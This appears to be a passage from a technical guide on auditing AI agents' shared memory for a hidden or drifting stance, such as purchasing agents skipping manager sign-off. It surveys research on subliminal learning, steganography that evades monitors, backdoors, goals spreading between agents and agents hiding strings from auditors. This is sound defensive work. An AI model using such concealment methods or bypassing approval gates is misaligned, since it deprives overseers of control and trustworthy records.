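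A fixed baseline becomes less useful as the organization's work changes. If the organization has spent a year buying medical supplies, almost any comparison with the original snapshot will show a large difference. The organization can then approve a new snapshot, but an authorized person should make that decision, because automatic replacement would again let slow drift reset the baseline. The auditor should keep the old snapshot and measure the stance in both. If the flagged share is 5% in the first approved snapshot and 8% in its replacement, the organization needs to decide whether it accepts that increase before the replacement becomes the baseline.

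Comparisons with the previous month still help show when something changed. If the distance from the approved snapshot has grown steadily since January but most of the increase in flagged notes came in one week of June, the auditor can look for a bulk rewrite or a change of model in that week. The auditor should also rerun the classifier on the approved snapshot whenever the classifier's underlying model changes. Otherwise the chart would compare the new model's labels with the old model's, and the flagged share could jump even if the notes hadn't changed.

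## Paraphrased and encoded content

Classifiers and snapshot comparisons can detect a stance only if it shows in the text of the notes, but some content influences agents in ways that are much harder to see. The table below orders content from easiest to hardest to read and lists the methods that can still detect each kind. No study discussed here compared all four methods on one store, so the table is an inference from how they work.

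| Content | Keyword search | Embedding search | Language-model reader | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Different words for the same idea** | Misses much of it | Finds most of it | Finds it | Detects it |
| **A leaning implied by examples** | Misses it | Finds the subject but not the leaning | Finds it if asked what the examples encourage | Detects it |
| **A leaning spread over many notes** | Misses it | Finds the notes but not the leaning | Finds it only by reading the notes together | Detects it if agents receive enough of the notes |
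| **A signal in text about something else** | Misses it | Misses it | Probably misses it | Detects it if the probes evoke it |
| **Vectors without their text** | Has nothing to search | Finds the subject | Has nothing to read | Detects it |
| **Cached model states** | Has nothing to search | Has nothing to compare | Works only with the model that made them | Detects it |

### Different words and implied leanings

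A keyword search for "sign-off" misses "Waiting for Ms Okafor's nod cost us the discount." The auditor can add "nod" and "green light" to the search, but agents can always phrase the idea another way. An embedding search does better because it compares meanings, but it also returns notes that defend sign-off, since they are about the same subject. The auditor then has to sort the notes by stance, which a language model can usually do. Ablation doesn't depend on the wording, provided that agents retrieve the notes.

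Examples can imply a leaning that no sentence expresses. "Placed the pump order at four, manager saw it on Monday, no complaints" recommends nothing, and a coder would probably label it "neither". But an agent that read twenty such notes could still conclude that nobody minds orders placed without sign-off. The agents that Shao and colleagues tested generalized from past successes in a similar way. A language-model reader can find this leaning, but it is more likely to do so if the auditor asks "What would a new agent conclude from these notes?" rather than "Does this note oppose sign-off?"

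Tone can also convey a leaning. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, trained a model to summarize loan applications and then decide each case from its summary alone. In the training data, English applicants always failed and Welsh applicants always succeeded. Training rewarded a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants, and penalized any explicit mention of nationality. The model predicted about 90% of the decisions correctly, compared with the 70% it would have reached by applying the legitimate rule that income must exceed expenses. A search for nationalities would find little in these summaries. But the original model, without this training, could extract at least as much information from them as the trained one, so an ordinary reader could have found the bias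 from their tone.

### Leanings spread over many notes

Each of the three hundred true notes about approval delays is readable and harmless on its own, so a reader has to see many together to notice the slant. A second 2026 paper called *MemAudit*, on recovering a user's hidden state, suggests a way to test whether a reader can do this. It simulates users with known but unstated characteristics, has an agent with memory help them over a series of tasks, and then has a reader reconstruct those characteristics from what the agent stored. The reader gets either the whole store or only the notes that a search returns.

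An auditor could adapt the paper's protocol by having test agents with a known leaning write notes, then asking a reader to identify the leaning, once from the whole store and once from only the retrieved notes. If the reader succeeds only with the whole store, reading individual retrievals isn't enough to find a stance like this one. The protocol concerns individual users, so somebody would have to check that it works for a stance shared among agents.

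Methods that look for a few harmful notes are poorly suited to finding a stance spread across many ordinary ones. Tan and colleagues rank notes by combining their effect on behavior with signs that they are structurally unusual, without needing examples of bad notes. Removing the highest-ranked notes substantially reduced the success of attacks in two test settings. An attacker's note is likely to have a large effect and may well look odd. But if 300 ordinary notes together produce an effect of 8 percentage points, each contributes about 0.03 points on average, which is too small for any practical ablation of single notes to detect. The auditor has to replace the notes in groups, for example all those about delays at once.

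Reading what agents write afterwards may not reveal the influence either. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studied simulated agents trying to persuade one another in networks of 18 to 42 members, and found that many changes of belief did not show in the agents' messages. The study used only five networks and two random seeds, so it is weak evidence about how common this is. Still, a purchasing agent could start to regard sign-off as optional without ever writing that it is.

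### Subliminal learning

Text can also carry a signal unrelated to its plain meaning. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in July 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a copy of a language model, the "teacher", that it loved owls, and had it produce sequences of numbers. After removing any output that referred to the trait, they trained another copy, the "student", on the numbers. The student then chose owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Students also picked up bad behavior from numbers produced by teachers trained to behave badly in a broad range of situations, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

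Gisler and colleagues' own experiment is closer to an audit of memory notes because it also used prose. They had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, sometimes with an instruction to love a particular animal. They used a language model to reject any paraphrase that changed the meaning and a keyword filter to remove references to the animal. They then trained copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

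Students of the dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of the neutral teacher did. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles but only 2 to 4 points for elephants, wolves and owls, and the result for owls could easily have been chance. The effects were about as large when the sentences insulted dolphins (18.1 points) or eagles (12.8 points). A second language model checked the accepted paraphrases for changes in meaning and rejected only about 2%, so a reader comparing them with the originals would have found almost nothing wrong, though no person checked a general sample.

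Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving the model's weights unchanged and learning a small addition to them. The effect was weak when the addition was very small or very large, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the prompt. In one experiment, a student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in 12.9% when it was empty. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

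*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* describes subliminal learning as fragile, while later work found it in many more settings. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) observed it in all eight new training tasks it tried, and presents a way to identify and block the transfer. But it also trained its student models with LoRA, so its results are compatible with those of Nief and colleagues. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that more complicated traits can transfer too. Training on unrelated data raised one student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%, and students trained only on numbers tried to hack a game in 58.3% of episodes.

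Most of the evidence suggests that a trait passes from teacher to student only if they share a base model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's in nearly the same direction. Undoing this shift in the student removed over half the effect. Shifting a model's activity in the direction of a trait made it better at predicting number sequences from a copy of itself with that trait, but shifting OLMo made it worse at predicting those from a different model, Qwen. The numbers seem to contain traces that produce the trait only in a model with the same internal structure.

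Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar limit when a student learned from a judge's scores instead of a teacher's text. The student acquired the judge's hidden preference, but Kim and Choi detected no transfer when a judge with the same preference ran on another model. However, Draganov and colleagues reported transfer between different models in 2025. Gisler and colleagues point out that the text in that study still contained associations with the trait after filtering, so closer inspection might have revealed the trait.

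All 60 agents in the purchasing organization may run on one model, so the requirement for a shared model offers little protection there.

### Reading notes without training on them

Subliminal learning changes a model's weights, but reading a memory store only adds notes to an agent's prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The numbers above therefore don't measure how much reading such text would change an agent's behavior.

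Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) ran the most relevant experiments on reading. In *Model Hypnosis*, they put a short story about a walk in the woods before an unrelated moral question. The model Qwen3-8B answered "no" with 94% probability after the original story, but "yes" with 99.93% probability after a paraphrase. No single phrase caused the change. Each word choice had a small effect, and these effects were roughly additive. Irrelevant lists and typos could also change answers, including those of some recent models that reason before they answer.

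The researchers searched for the most effective combinations, so the result doesn't mean that ordinary notes have this much influence. In models that didn't reason first, the range they could reach was about ten times the standard deviation among random versions of the same text. In a store where nobody has selected the wording, many small effects will probably point in different directions and largely cancel. They might cancel less if the same model wrote every note, because its phrasing habits would repeat, but the paper didn't test this. It also measured answers to simple two-way questions, not actions such as placing an order.

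Whether two agents share the same underlying model matters less when one reads the other's text than when one is trained on it. Most texts that pushed one model towards an answer also pushed other models towards it, although this transfer was clearly better than chance for only some kinds of text. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) found that a bias could pass through apparently unrelated messages in a chain of six agents, though it weakened further along the chain. Even messages about randomly chosen numbers affected the agents' answers.

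An agent can react to features of a note that are unrelated to its meaning, but in the published demonstrations, researchers set out to produce this effect. Large effects of this kind would be surprising in a store of ordinary work notes.

The training results would apply directly if the organization used its notes or session records to train a model, so an auditor should ask whether it does. If so, filtering the text for mentions of sign-off won't be enough, as Gisler and colleagues' experiment shows. The auditor should also test the trained model with an empty store and compare it with the model before training, because any leaning it acquired would be in its weights.

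### Memory stored as vectors or model states

A vector database is hard to read if it keeps only the embedding of each note and discards the text. The auditor can still search it with the model that made the embeddings, and might find that 200 vectors lie close to "skip sign-off". But the vectors may not show whether those notes support or oppose skipping sign-off, and the auditor has no text to check.

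Cached model states are even harder to audit. When a language model reads a text, it computes intermediate numbers, called a KV cache, which software can save so that another agent can continue without rereading the text. Only the model that produced the cache can interpret it, so an auditor can't use a different model to check it independently. The auditor can load the cache into the original model and ask what it contains, but the cache then influences the model's answer.

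*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and a co-author, 2026) argues that organizations should treat such caches as security-sensitive. The researchers tested a check that ties each cache to its agent, session and model, and to a digital fingerprint of its contents. The check accepted all 774 genuine caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. This helps against tampering, but a cache that already carried a stance when the agent saved it would pass.

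Ablation still works because no one has to read the memory. The auditor has the same model read neutral notes of similar length, saves the resulting cache, and compares agents that start from it with agents that start from the original cache. If the organization keeps the source text with every vector and cache, the auditor can use all the other methods too. This is probably the most valuable precaution, and it requires only extra storage.

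### Measuring what one reader can use and another can't

If content is hidden from ordinary readers but useful to certain agents, those agents should gain more from it than an ordinary reader does. Anwar and colleagues turn this into a measure of steganography, the practice of hiding information in something that looks innocent. They compare a receiver, which may understand the hidden content, with a "sentinel", a trusted reader of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both do the same task with and without the text. For a reader $r$ with an average score of $U_r$, the usable information in the text is

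$$I_r = U_r(\text{with the text}) - U_r(\text{without it})$$

and the steganographic gap is

$$\Delta_{\text{steg}} = I_{\text{receiver}} - I_{\text{sentinel}}$$

The normalized gap is the gap divided by $I_{\text{receiver}}$. It is 0 when the sentinel gains as much from the text as the receiver does, and 1 when the sentinel gains nothing. Strictly, each $U_r$ is the best score that any reader of that type could achieve, but the experiments use the scores of particular models.

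Suppose repeated ablations have identified 100 bundles of notes that make purchasing agents skip sign-off more often and 100 that don't. The auditor has the purchasing agents' own model and a different model of similar ability sort the bundles into these groups. Without seeing the notes, both can only guess, and get 50% right. With the notes, the purchasing agents' model gets 74% right and the other model gets 56%. The gains are 24 and 6 points, so the gap is 18 points. The normalized gap is $18/24 = 0.75$, which means the other model misses three quarters of the gain that the purchasing agents' model gets from the notes.

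In one test, Anwar and colleagues trained models to use private code words while tracking a series of coin flips. With a sentinel that had none of the code words, the normalized gap was 0.92 for a model with a larger code and 0.70 for one with a smaller code. With a sentinel that had the smaller code, the gap for the larger-code model was 0.29. Pairs of identical models had a gap of about zero. In another test, the gap grew as the researchers trained a model on more examples of encoded reasoning.

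These results show that the measure responds to hidden content that researchers deliberately created. The paper didn't test it on a memory store, so the results don't show how well it would find unknown content there. A store meets two of the conditions that Anwar and colleagues set, because an auditor can give saved notes to any reader and check the results without placing real orders. The remaining condition is that the effects appear during the test, and a stance that affects only year-end orders might have no visible effect then.

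The choice of sentinel can change the result. A much weaker sentinel can produce a negative gap, because it has more to gain from any help in the text. In the test with encoded reasoning, sentinels from the receiver's own model family had smaller gaps than newer models from another family, perhaps because they could partly decode the text. Giving a sentinel more time to reason also reduced the gap. It makes sense to try several sentinels, including one from the same family as the agents.

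The choice of task matters just as much. With one set of partly encoded texts, the gap was near zero when readers had to solve the original problems but large when they had to spot certain remarks. An auditor who asks about supplier addresses will learn nothing about hidden attitudes to sign-off. Even the sorting task above could fail, because a model may react to a note's wording without being able to report it. Both models would then sort only 50% of the notes correctly, even though the notes still affected what agents did.

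Notes with a gap of zero can still be harmful. The biased loan summaries had no positive gap because anyone could read their tone. The gap measures how well content is hidden from a particular reader, and a stance in plain language can do as much damage as a hidden one.

### The rewriting test

An auditor who has found an effect can use a simpler test to learn whether it comes from the notes' meaning or their wording. The auditor uses a different model from the agents' to paraphrase every note, then repeats the ablation. The auditor also needs to paraphrase the neutral notes so that the two conditions still match in style. As before, the software should search the original notes and substitute the paraphrases afterwards.

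Suppose the original effect is 8 points. The auditor also asks agents 100 factual questions about the notes, such as delivery times and the limit for sign-off, and they get 92 right with the original notes. Three results are possible:

| Effect after rewriting | Factual answers correct after rewriting | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 90 | The effect lies mainly in the meaning. |
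| 1 point | 90 | The effect came from the wording, or the rewriting softened the attitude in the notes. |
| 1 point | 60 | The rewriting lost content, so the auditor has to repeat the test with a better version. |

The middle result is the hardest to interpret. A rewriting model might turn "Worth doing whenever approval looks slow" into "This can be done if approval is slow", which keeps the facts but drops the encouragement. A test of factual recall won't detect that loss, so it helps to compare a sample of the original and restated notes and check whether the stance label changes. If the label and the facts are unchanged but the effect has disappeared, something in the original wording probably caused the effect.

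The auditor also needs more probes than for the original ablation. With 200 probes, each effect has a standard error of about 2.6 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between two effects has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so the 95% interval for a fall from 8 points to 1 runs from about 0 to 14. With 800 probes, the interval runs from about 3 to 11. If the effect went from 8 points to 7, the auditor still couldn't tell whether it had fallen, but could conclude that most of it had survived.

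One rewrite isn't enough, because a rewritten store may change behavior simply by using different words. Boix-Adsera and Tessler found that rewording the text around a list could greatly shift a model's answers, even though the items on the list kept the same relative effects. The auditor can have two or three models each restate the notes, and average the effects. Using several models also helps if one of them adds a trait of its own, as the paraphrasing model did in Gisler and colleagues' experiment. That effect required training, and there is little reason to expect it to be large when agents only read the notes, but a rewriting model with its own stance on approvals could also change the notes more openly.

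A human reader may not notice an effect that survives rewriting. In *Model Hypnosis*, the choice of animals in an irrelevant list influenced the answers, and a faithful rewrite would keep the same animals. Incidental mentions of products in a purchasing store could in theory have a similar effect. Rewriting also leaves a slanted selection of facts intact. "Mainly in the meaning" therefore covers everything that a faithful rewrite preserves, even if it seems irrelevant to sign-off.

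Anwar and colleagues raise similar objections to a test for hidden content in a model's written reasoning, which they attribute to Anthropic. Anthropic trains one copy of a model on the original reasoning and another on a paraphrase, then compares their performance. If they perform equally well, a hidden code may have survived the paraphrasing, and if the second copy does worse, the paraphrase may have dropped a legitimate step. The rewriting test for notes involves no training, because agents just read the notes, which removes one complication, but the other ambiguities remain.

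### What ablation can miss

Ablation can detect influence in every row of the table, but only if the probes evoke the stance. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives a reason to use a wide range of probes. It measured how training a student on text from a teacher with one trait, such as a favorite color, affected the student's other traits. Transfer tended to stay within clusters of similar traits, and the effect on a similar trait could be larger than on the original one. This effect also came from training, but if something similar happened with notes, a leaning that began as impatience with sign-off might affect how agents treat legal review more than how they treat sign-off. An auditor whose 200 probes were all about sign-off would then underestimate it.

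A stance may also appear only under certain conditions. *Beyond Owls* tested whether a student could learn a backdoor (a behavior that appears only with a particular trigger) from unrelated data. Notes can create conditional behavior much more openly. If all the stories about skipping sign-off involve orders in the last week of a quarter, agents may pass every probe dated in May. The auditor can reduce this risk by varying dates, suppliers, amounts and deadlines, but can't rule out a condition that nobody thought of.

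A positive result can also have several explanations. An 8-point effect could come from notes implying that managers are too busy, that the €10,000 limit is out of date, or that speed matters most. These would all increase skipping, but they call for different corrections. The auditor can narrow this down with probes for which the explanations predict different behavior. If agents go ahead when the manager is away but wait when she is at her desk, a belief about busy managers is more likely than a general preference for speed.

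If nobody has a good guess, the auditor could use Pope and colleagues' method for finding unexpected side effects to compare how agents respond when given the real store and when given neutral notes. The auditor doesn't need to understand the notes to do this.

### Accidental opacity and intended concealment

Content can be hard to read even when no one tried to hide it. Agents develop shorthand, summaries lose their context, and developers choose cached states because they are fast. Concealment is intentional when a person or an agent arranged the content so that an overseer wouldn't find it. None of the four detection methods can distinguish intentional concealment from content that is unintentionally hard to read. Anwar and colleagues show an example of strange wording in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and consider it unclear whether the wording was harmless or an attempt at encoding.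 They also warn that hidden content can look entirely normal.

The evidence for accidental effects in memory stores is indirect. Dabas and colleagues found that notes about a user's private habits changed professional decisions, even when the two shared no vocabulary. The notes were readable, but an auditor searching for attitudes to approval gates would have missed them. On the message board in the Hugging Face incident, agents immediately understood very terse messages, which suggests that a shorthand can arise among copies of one model. Neither case shows that an ordinary store has acquired a stance through wording alone.

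The evidence on intentional concealment comes from agents that followed instructions to hide something. In *StegoMemory*, Mukhopadhyay and Nair (2026) told 13 models to conceal short strings in ordinary-looking responses. In 29.8% of 14,000 trials, the hidden string survived the step that writes the response to memory. This shows that a memory store can carry hidden data. It doesn't show that a stance can be hidden in the same way, or that agents hide content from auditors on their own initiative.

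Agents can also spread a goal without hiding it. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes agents that used ordinary messages to persuade others to adopt a goal and wrote it into files, where it survived after the agents' working context was cleared. The goal did not spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas. Because goals can spread openly, an auditor with limited time should read the plain text thoroughly before looking for codes.

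If no reader can explain a remaining effect, the auditor should report it as unexplained. Calling it concealment requires evidence of intent, such as an instruction to hide something or reasoning in which an agent plans to avoid review. Session records are the best place to look for either. The organization can withdraw the notes responsible as soon as an ablation identifies them, even if the effect is still unexplained.
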